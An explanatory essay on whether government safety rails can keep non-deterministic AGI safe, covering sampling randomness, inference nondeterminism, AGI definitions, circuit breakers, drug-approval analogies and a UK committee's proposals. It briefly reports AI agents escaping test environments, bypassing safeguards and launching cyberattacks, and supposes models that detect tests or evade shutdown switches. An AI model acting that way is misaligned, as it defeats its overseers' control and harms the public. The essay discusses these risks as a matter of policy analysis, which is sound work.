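# Can governments keep non-deterministic AGI safe by imposing safety rails?

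## What non-deterministic AGI and government safety rails mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across most cognitive work. No existing system meets a definition of AGI that the field agrees on. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and the systems they already sell can plan, write software and operate a computer with little supervision. Those systems are non-deterministic, so the same request can produce a different answer or action each time. People disagree about whether governments can make such systems safe by imposing requirements on those who build and run them.

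Part of the disagreement comes from engineering. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, a developer often has to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, such arguments have worked because engineers build to a precise specification, analyse how the machine can fail, and count on the same inputs producing the same outputs. This approach doesn't suit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of data towards a simple objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and find out afterwards what they can do. Lee and colleagues still think assurance is possible, provided developers keep revising the argument as they discover more. Others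 want governments to impose rails now, while some would leave the matter to developers and courts, some would demand proof or fixed limits, and some would stop AGI from being built. Much of the disagreement is about what "non-deterministic" means.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

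pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. A separate program, the decoder, selects one token and appends it to the text. Then the computation runs again for the next token.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system handling a refund request. Four tokens are possible: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent. At 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9 per cent and that of denial falls almost to zero. At 2, the probability of denial rises to 7.9 per cent.

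The decoder can take the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding and which is what "temperature zero" usually means in practice. Or it can sample, by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and taking the token whose slice of that interval contains the number. At a temperature of 1, then, about one customer in fifty would get a refusal only because of the random number.

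The random numbers used in sampling come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called a seed. With the same seed, model, text and numerical conditions, the draws repeat exactly. Sampling is the easiest source of variation for an operator to switch off.

Switching off the randomness would not make the outputs easy to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens. Users could type as many different prompts of that length, so a tester could not check every case even if the model always gave the same output for the same prompt.

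### Variation that remains at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server that answers many users groups their requests into batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This slightly changes the model's scores for possible next tokens. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can swap their order, and all the text after that point may be different.

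*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the engineer Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measures the effect. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to numerical routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

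Both birthplaces are correct, and the difference was harmless. The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it can't be treated as a general rate. The experiment does show that this kind of variation has a known cause and that engineers can remove it, although doing so slows the server. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the lab's server took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests in its normal mode and 42 seconds in the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent after developers built the fix into SGLang, a program for running language models.

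Not all providers accept that tradeoff. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes production systems giving different answers at temperature zero. Besides batching, the number and version of the graphics processors can change the answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain. Some researchers think deterministic inference is a mistake, and *Stochastic CHAOS* claims in its subtitle that it "kills".

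Whether a system counts as deterministic depends on what counts as its input, so a law that required "deterministic AI" would have to define the input. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server running a model is deterministic: given exactly the same set of requests from all its users, it returns exactly the same outputs. But a single user cannot see or control the other requests, so for that user the same request can produce different results.

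The remaining source of variation lies outside the server. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Its surroundings change between runs because people edit web pages, databases gain rows, and colleagues may or may not reply. Hydari and Iqbal observe that setting a seed doesn't prevent a web page from changing. Agents also magnify small differences in text. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" on one run and "active" or "pending" on the next. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but the agent goes on to handle different records. Investigators can replay a run if someone recorded every tool result, but this doesn't determine what the agent will do in future runs. For an AGI working in the open world, the surroundings would probably be the largest source of variation,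 and no server setting removes it.

### Four properties that the debate merges

Non-determinism is easily confused with related properties. FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks for the financial industry, defines the term as different outputs for the same input and in the next sentence calls this "unpredictability". It also lists slight rephrasing of a prompt as a cause, although a rephrased prompt is a different input. The practical problems it describes are real. A bug that appears on one run and disappears on the next is hard to diagnose, and a bank may get two different risk assessments from the same file. But policymakers need to distinguish these properties, because a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged.

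| Property | What it means | Worry about AGI that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-deterministic | The same input can give different outputs or actions | A system passes a test today and fails the same test tomorrow |
| Unpredictable | Developers and regulators cannot foresee in practice what the system will do, whether or not it is deterministic | Nobody can list its harmful actions in advance, so nobody can write a rule against each |
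| Opaque | Nobody can trace how the system's inner workings led to a given output | An inspector cannot tell a safe system from one that behaves well only under test |
| Adaptive | Behaviour changes as the system learns, as its operators update it, or as people and other systems adjust to it | The system a regulator approved is no longer the one in operation |

A deterministic system can be unpredictable. The rule xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ) turns one number between 0 and 1 into another and involves no chance. If it is run from 0.300000 and again from 0.300001, the gap between the two sequences roughly doubles at each step on average until, after about twenty steps, they no longer resemble each other. Someone who knows the starting number to only six digits can apply the rule perfectly and still fail to forecast later values.

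A fair die is the reverse case. Its next throw is unpredictable, but the result will always be between one and six, and in 600 throws the number of sixes will nearly always fall between 73 and 127. Economists would call this risk, because the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities can be estimated. They would use the word uncertainty for situations that lack one or both. Chance in a language model can also have hard limits. Under a setting called top-k, the decoder draws only from the k most probable tokens. Setting k to 2 in the refund example reduces the probability of a denial from 1.9 per cent to exactly zero. But this limit applies only to that step and that context, and an agent can assemble a harmful plan from individually harmless tokens.

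Opacity is a separate problem. A developer can inspect a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fully determine its scores, but Lee and colleagues note that nobody can yet derive a causal account of the model's behaviour from them. This undermines safety arguments that trace a failure to a component. Adaptation can occur even where the parameters stay fixed. Many applications run on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice, so the version that passed the assessment may no longer be in use. Many agents and people responding to one another form what theorists call a complex adaptive system, in which small changes can have large effects.

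The Thinking Machines fix shows how different these properties are. It made 1,000 answers identical, but it didn't help anyone predict the model's output for an untried prompt or explain why the model put Feynman in Queens, and it would not keep the answers the same after the model's next update. Randomness does make testing harder, because one clean run proves little and testers have to estimate a failure rate, the share of runs in which a system does a specified harmful thing. But the worries about AGI are mostly about unpredictability, opacity and adaptation, which a perfectly repeatable AGI would still have.

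### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. It scores them on ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, each weighted at 10 per cent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Google DeepMind ranks systems by level of performance and breadth. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills.

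These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the main families of definition, the claim held only under the performance-based one. It couldn't be judged under the economic one without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person selected and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is better evidence that the definitions conflict than of what today's models can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to any comparison with humans as a test of AGI, arguing that human cognition isn't general.

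The conflict became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the company's launch materials made no such formal claim. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but only 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up that allows comparison between companies. The organisation that runs the test said the result did not prove AGI, because the test's environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

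Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Casual readers might treat these two ideas as one, despite the 69-year gap. But the study also finds that people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

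Aguilera Briones argues that a statute triggered by "AGI" would give great power to whoever defines the term. Lawmakers can avoid the word by tying duties to something measurable, such as a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. For discussion, it is good enough to define AGI broadly as a system that matches people across most cognitive work, though the evidence comes from today's frontier models and agents.

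Some of that evidence may not apply to AGI. Today's dominant design samples its output token by token, and an AGI of another design might not sample at all. But GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI would require a system to keep learning after its release. Experience with models whose parameters stay fixed may therefore understate how adaptive an AGI would be.

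### Safety rails and technical safeguards

People in this field use "guardrail" for both software and laws. A technical safeguard is a mechanism in or around an AI system that prevents, limits or detects harmful behaviour. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing safeguards into training that instils rules in the model, filters that intercept an agent's actions as it runs, and audits that look for violations afterwards. A safety rail is a requirement that a government imposes by law on those who build, supply or run AI systems. A company can install a safeguard voluntarily, or a safety rail can require it to. A safety rail affects an AI system only through the people and firms it applies to, who can obey it, ignore it or move abroad.

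A rail can attach at several places:

- The developer's conduct. Governments can require a firm to test its models, report accidents, publish a safety plan or submit a safety case. Such duties bind the firm whatever its model turns out to do, which is their appeal when nobody can foresee the outputs. A firm can also fulfil every one of them and still release something dangerous.
- The model. The law can demand an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, before release, or forbid the release of a model with a stated capability. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it, such a rule has to bite before publication, since nobody can recall the copies.
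- The system around the model: the tools an agent may use, the logs it leaves, the payments that need a human signature, the means of shutting it down.
- The use. A legislature can prohibit or license AI in particular jobs, say in medical diagnosis or the control of weapons. This suits a product with a known purpose better than it suits a general system that can turn to almost anything.
- The computing hardware. Advanced chips and large data centres are physical things that officials can count, license or keep from export. Rails here control who can build or run a large system, and leave open how it behaves.

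Rails on the surrounding system show most clearly why the kind of safeguard matters. Hydari and Iqbal advise operators to check an agent's action and its details before the action takes effect. Suppose a fixed piece of code blocks every refund above 100 dollars. The code gives the same verdict however the agent phrases its request, so the agent's randomness no longer matters for that harm. This advantage is lost if the operator uses another language model for the check. Bandara and colleagues, who favour having agents reason about rules before they act, concede that the same query about a rule can produce different rulings on different runs. Fixed code is also limited, because someone must think of the harm and describe it exactly before writing the check. A ban on refunds above 100 dollars is easy to code, but a ban on anything that would seriously harm a customer is not.

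A measure must also be binding to count as a safety rail, wherever it attaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that the US government reviewed Astra before its release under a voluntary framework that expressly disclaims any power of prior approval. That review was therefore not a safety rail. The European Commission does have legal powers to evaluate a model, but only once the model is on the market.

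## The case for rails imposed by government

Unpredictability alone is a weak reason to regulate anything, since plenty of harmless things are unpredictable. The case for safety rails also depends on who gets hurt and on what a careful developer stands to lose. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI systems can cause serious harm that nobody foresaw, including the people who built them.
2. Much of this harm falls on outsiders, who neither built the system nor chose to use it.
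3. Competition punishes a developer that slows down for the sake of safety.
4. Only a state can bind every developer at once.
5. So the state must impose safeguards.

There is good evidence that today's systems have caused unforeseen harm. The Centre for Future Generations article *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite thorough testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions later, more serious failures in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

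An incident that nobody foresaw can still belong to a known type of harm. Researchers had warned for years that an agent might escape from a test, though they could not say which agent would do it, when, or what it would attack. A government can write rules against a known type of harm without predicting each instance, as it does with fire codes. It is harder to write rules for types of harm that nobody has imagined, and it is unclear how many of those to expect. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

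Economists call the harm to outsiders an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. Suppose a release would earn a developer £10 million and carries a 1 per cent chance of doing £5 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is £50 million, five times the gain, but a developer that bears none of it still profits by going ahead. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes real cases of cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies in 2026, and reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents. If courts reliably made developers pay for all such damage, the cost would no longer be external and this premise would be much weaker. People who would leave safety to the courts hope for roughly this outcome.

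Competition can discourage developers from testing for safety. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. If both spend six months on testing, or both skip it, each earns 50. If only one tests, it earns 30 and its rival earns 70. Each developer therefore earns 20 more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them, even though each would earn just as much if both tested. If a rule requires both to test, neither loses revenue to the other by testing.

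In real markets, competition doesn't rule out caution. Buyers may pay more for a system they trust, and developers sometimes hold back. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late 2026 that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. But competition does seem to put cautious firms at a disadvantage. CFG cites Uber, whose engineers disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car partly because they feared it would make the car look worse than its competitors. The car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Amodei has also asked for legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes a November essay in which he proposed legal principles that included audits and measures to manage the pace of development.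 A firm that feared being undercut would want such rules, but so might an established firm that expected them to burden smaller rivals.

States can bind more AI developers than anyone else can, and two of them, the United States and China, can bind most of the important ones. Companies can sign a pact, but it won't bind a rival that refuses to sign. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents from several organisations share an environment, no single organisation can control the whole of it. Other states have less power over developers. The Commons committee says that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain can set conditions for selling AI in Britain, but it can't send inspectors to a training run in California.

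Even if these premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They show that developers left to themselves will probably provide too little safety and that a state could compel them to provide more, but not that the state would know what to require. The argument also has to assume that some available safeguard would prevent more harm than it causes, even for systems whose behaviour nobody can list in advance.

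### Rules for a complex adaptive system

*A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani, 2024) tries to supply that premise. It is a working paper written in January 2024 for India's Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister, of which Sanyal is a member. Neither the council nor the Indian government endorses its views.

They argue that AI is the same kind of system as an ant colony, a brain or a city, whose parts adapt to one another so that nobody can predict how the whole will behave by studying the parts. One of their examples is a facial recognition system whose settings come from a separate search algorithm. If that algorithm develops unexpectedly, the finished system can change drastically. On this view, regulators who begin with an impact assessment are trying to forecast the unpredictable, and they should instead set boundaries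 and watch what happens inside them.

On these grounds the paper criticizes every major regulatory regime of the time. It argues that American self-regulation and Britain's laissez-faire approach risk lacking any means of enforcement. It also argues that China's bureaucratic control could fail with cascading effects, and its evidence is the disputed theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. Its objection to the European Union's risk classes is that they assume someone can classify the risks of a non-deterministic system.

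The example of the die shows that non-determinism doesn't prevent regulators from sorting AI into risk classes. Unpredictability is a better objection, but regulators can often still rank uses by what is at stake. An error in software that sets drug doses matters more than an error in software that recommends films, whatever the error is. Sanyal and colleagues rely on such rankings themselves when they ask for extra approvals before "high-risk actions" and suggest categorising apps by risk level. LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a risk-based law in September 2026, even though its chairman said that AI's impact was hard to predict accurately.

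The objection is much stronger for general-purpose systems, which have no fixed use to rank, and for harms that arise from interactions between systems. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) explains that discrimination or market distortion can emerge when models, data, business incentives and users interact, though none of these is a problem on its own. A regulator could therefore inspect and approve each part separately without preventing the harm.

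Sanyal and colleagues propose five measures in place of prediction. The most distinctive is partitioning, a strict separation between AI systems, like firebreaks in a forest, regardless of how risky each system appears. A fault that spreads to everything it can reach would take down all of 1,000 connected systems, but only 50 if engineers had divided them into 20 sealed groups of 50, even if nobody had predicted the fault.

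The forest comparison is imperfect because fire has to spread from tree to tree, whereas a flaw can appear in all 20 groups without crossing a wall if they all run the same model. Partitions also make agents less useful, because much of their value comes from reaching other systems. The paper accepts this drawback and says that states should discourage an "Internet of Everything".

They would also require manual overrides, so that trained staff can halt or redirect a system, and authorisation points, where several qualified people must approve a dangerous action before it takes effect. Some existing laws have similar provisions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of forty legal instruments, records a stop-button provision in the EU's AI Act but no halting provision in Utah's AI Policy Act. An override works only if its operator notices the problem in time and the system can't get around the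 switch. The second condition is less likely to hold for an AGI than for a chatbot.

The remaining measures are more familiar from other industries. For transparency, the authors want open licensing of core algorithms, standard factsheets on training data and known limitations, and regular audits. For accountability, they want incident reports and liability rules fixed in advance, so that developers have "skin in the game". A specialist regulator would monitor systems in real time and keep separate registries of algorithms and unforeseen events. The second registry seems a particularly good idea, because it would help developers of later systems anticipate harms that nobody foresaw in earlier ones. Opening the algorithms may help less than the authors hope, because the trained parameters would remain opaque.

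### What would trip a circuit breaker for AI?

Sanyal and colleagues' main precedent is financial regulation. Traders react to one another and nobody can forecast prices reliably, yet governments regulate markets with specialist agencies, audited accounts, personal liability and limits on borrowing. They also use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too far.

In the United States, the market-wide breaker is based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. Since 2013, the thresholds have been falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3.25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. India's thresholds are 10, 15 and 20 per cent, and they apply to rises as well as falls. The American breaker tripped four times in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread, without needing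 a rule specific to pandemics.

A circuit breaker of this kind is attractive for AI because it works without anyone knowing why prices are falling. But it depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Markets have an agreed number that shows when something is wrong, and decades of records that show what a normal day looks like. An exchange can halt all trading at once. Pausing trading also does fairly little damage, whereas an AI agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer or while balancing a power grid may cause the harm the pause was meant to prevent.

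*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests monitoring networks of AI agents for a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents accumulating an abnormal share of resources, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. Mild warnings would lead to higher transaction costs or limits on how often particular agents could act. The most serious would lead to a pause in all non-essential agent activity until someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

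These are sensible candidates, but each could rise for innocent reasons. Transactions between shopping agents, for example, would presumably surge before Christmas. Even a monitor that checked once a minute and gave a false alarm in only one check out of 10,000 would halt the system about once a week. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real emergencies. Nobody has the data to choose a good threshold for AGI, although trials on today's agents could at least show how often a given trigger misfires. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, also treat AI as a complex adaptive system and still think that risk thresholds should trigger intervention, so one can accept the theory and still use thresholds.

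A safeguard that looks prudent for one AI agent can do more harm than having none when every agent has it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents sold their holdings once they had lost 3 per cent. In 400 of 450 shocks, this rule turned the shock into a price collapse of more than half, because each wave of selling pushed more agents past their own limit. The paper recommends that a breached limit halt the agent instead of making it sell. It also recommends a separate fast path of simple, pre-set safety actions that doesn't wait for the language model, because one of the trading systems in the study took more than four minutes to reach a decision. The simulation can't show how often real markets would fail like this.

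Two alternatives avoid the need for a numerical trigger. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, which would give people and other systems time to respond. The delay applies every time, so nobody has to detect an emergency first, but it slows harmless transactions too. The other option is to let officials decide. A panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended in late 2026 that the state should be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Officials can consider factors that no index measures, but they can also hesitate or face pressure from a company that employs thousands of voters.

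Some critics reject the comparison with finance. In *How Power Works*, the Substack writer carneross objects to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an AI standards body modelled on American financial regulators. He argues that financial regulation failed to prevent the crash of 2008 because regulators did not anticipate new instruments built on bad mortgages. He also thinks that finance is merely complicated, whereas AI is complex and therefore beyond the control of any central authority. That distinction looks doubtful because traders react strongly to one another, and a system that no authority can control may still be open to influence. His point about 2008 is harder to answer, because circuit breakers respond to falling prices and the danger before 2008 built up while prices were rising. Sanyal and colleagues' claim that market regulation has "proven effective" over decades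 of turmoil is too generous, though they concede that markets have no equivalent of an AI system that repeatedly improves itself.

### Medicines as a second precedent

Medicines may be a better precedent than markets for approving something whose effects vary and that nobody fully understands. The same pill can help one patient, do nothing for another and harm a third. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of how it works. Regulators deal with this statistically, by requiring manufacturers to run trials that compare a drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. They approve the drug for a stated use if its benefits appear to outweigh its harms.

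Companies and regulators keep monitoring a drug after it is approved and goes on sale, because trials miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no case at all. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval in the United States, when tens of millions of people had already taken it. In a trial with roughly 1,300 people in each group, 46 of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, against 26 on the placebo. No single heart attack could have revealed the added risk, since people also have heart attacks without the drug.

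Several parts of this system would carry over to AI. The regulator can approve a product without explaining how it works, even if its results vary between cases. The manufacturer must produce the evidence, and approval stays provisional. The comparison is fairly close for a narrow product, such as a model that reads X-rays.

The analogy with drug approval is weaker for general-purpose systems and weaker still for AGI. A drug has a stated use and stays chemically the same after approval, but CFG notes that customers can remove a model's safety training for as little as $200, and that future agents may keep learning after release. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Drug side effects mostly strike patients independently, so regulators can count the early cases and withdraw the product before too many people are harmed. Copies of one AI model could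 fail together, and the first case might be a catastrophe. A drug is also harmless while it stays in the laboratory, but someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer had applied for approval. CFG concludes that states should intervene before development by defining which systems are too risky to build.

### The Commons committee's "Guardrails for growth"

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed recent British case for rails on 18 November 2026, a month after it began its inquiry. The committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes a first session at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded.

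Britain had no law specifically for frontier AI at that point. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. It can't require developers to show it a model before release, and it can't act when its assessment differs from the company's. The House of Commons committee identified ten gaps. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the remedies the committee wants, including a new regulator separate from AISI.

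| Gap in British safeguards | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers set them, using AISI's technical evidence |
| No legal power to gain access to models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A regulator that can require it |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Power to pause high-risk training and testing |
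| No safety evidence required before release | Mandatory assessments under independent scrutiny |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Reports of incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a system | Power to delay, prohibit or suspend it |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards before such a release |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain |
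| Poor protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

Most of these rails govern what the developer does. The controls on training and internal use address the weakness in the medicines comparison because they apply before a product exists.

The committee recommends five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing AI, and international cooperation leading to a convention. It says each has limits on its own, and combining them might fill some of the gaps. Targeted rules can't cover a harm nobody has thought of, but a general duty might. A duty on developers does little to stop a criminal who runs a copied model, so criminal law has to apply to the user. Digital rights give a remedy to people the other measures failed to protect. But a general duty is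 vague. A developer may reasonably ask what it must do to prevent a harm it can't foresee, and the answer would have to come from the regulator or from years of court cases.

The committee's most important claim is that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. At present, companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The argument for change is that science alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Scientists might estimate that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling a major attack each year, but they can't determine from that whether cheaper software is worth the risk. The people exposed to the risk also have no vote at the company.

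A government that wants economic growth has a reason to tolerate risk too, since the same report estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output. But voters can remove a government, and the committee wants the public to know who set the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. Parliament can set a limit even if AI is unpredictable, because it can decide how much harm is too much without predicting how that harm would happen. Someone would still have to judge whether a particular system was likely to exceed the limit.

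### Do regulators know enough, and can rules keep up?

Many people who accept this argument doubt that governments are competent to act on it. The companies have the models, the computers and most of the specialists. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called the £10 million set aside to help British regulators cope with AI "clearly insufficient". AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

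Supporters reply that AISI shows what a government can do when it pays for expertise. Even the committee that wants a new regulator describes AISI as an internationally recognised centre for testing AI. Under the proposed division of labour, AISI's scientists would supply the evidence and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. A regulator also doesn't have to know more than the developer if the developer must prove its claims, as drug companies do. And some of what governments don't know about AI models results from their lack of power. The 2024 committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, could not get some developers' models for testing before release. A legal right of access might have solved that problem, which hiring more experts would not have done.

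Governments could also rely on outside auditors, though CalMatters quotes a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as saying that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The Californian panel suggested that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that no company could choose its own auditor. This seems a good answer to the conflict of interest, but it would not ease the shortage of qualified people, for whom regulators, auditors and laboratories all compete.

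The other worry is speed. AISI has warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though IBTimes UK reports that the institute is "highly uncertain" about the pace. A rule written for this year's models may be useless or harmful in two years. An earlier British government used this as a reason to have neither a specific AI regulator nor an AI statute. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* says that government cited flexibility and agility.

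Sanyal and colleagues answer that a specialist regulator could adjust its rules continually. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees that regulation must become more flexible and proposes a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. The Californian panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents to regulators from 15 days to 48 hours.

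Updating rules faster helps only up to a point, because companies react to them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes regulation and technology as evolving together, with a rule changing what companies do and their response changing what the rule means in practice. For example, a duty that applied only to models above a certain size would encourage companies to build models just below that size. Regulators would have to watch for such effects and correct them, and their corrections would sometimes make things worse.

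The faster a regulator can rewrite its rules, the less time Parliament has to examine them. One solution is to put the rules that rarely need to change in statute and leave the rest to the regulator. For example, Parliament could forbid the release of any system that gives substantial help with building a biological weapon, and let the regulator revise the tests for this as often as it liked. The prohibition would go out of date slowly because it describes a harm rather than a technology. The regulator would still need a statute to give it these powers, and in November 2026 the committee was asking for a bill in the next parliamentary session.

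## The case for leaving safety to developers, courts and insurers

Even a regulator with all the powers the Commons committee wants would have to write most of its rules before it knew what would go wrong. Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, thinks this approach can't work for generative AI, which produces text, images or software. Her report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, recommends dealing with harm after it happens.

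Howell's argument depends on the difference between risk and uncertainty. A risk manager lists the possible outcomes, estimates how likely each one is and chooses a control for it. Howell accepts that this probably suits older "symbolic" AI, which is rooted in mathematical and engineering precision. Generative models tend towards endless variety, and people use them in markets, offices and schools that nobody fully understands either. Nobody can therefore list every outcome, and the controls don't cover harms missing from the list. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns about these systems. She wants rules for particular uses of AI, not for AI in general, and good ways of compensating people for harm. She suggests that insurance is "arguably" a better way forward than risk management.

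Sanyal and colleagues argued for firebreaks and off switches from a similar premise. They also think that unpredictability defeats impact assessments, but they want more government, while Howell wants less. They diverge when Howell concludes that regulation can't prevent a harm because nobody can know it in advance. That follows for a rule that names a harm, but not for a firebreak, which limits the damage from a fault whatever the fault is.

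Howell could accept this and still object that a firebreak definitely cuts useful connections, while nobody can estimate its benefit. The disagreement is then about how bad the unknown harms could be. Learning from mistakes is sensible if somebody can pay for the damage each time and everyone else can carry on. Howell acknowledges that some people fear for human survival, but compensation could not make up for human extinction. LawAI, a research organisation that studies law and AI, also starts from profound uncertainty about what advanced AI will do. It nevertheless assumes that a technology so important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight, and wants governments to keep their options open.

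### Liability for an act nobody foresaw

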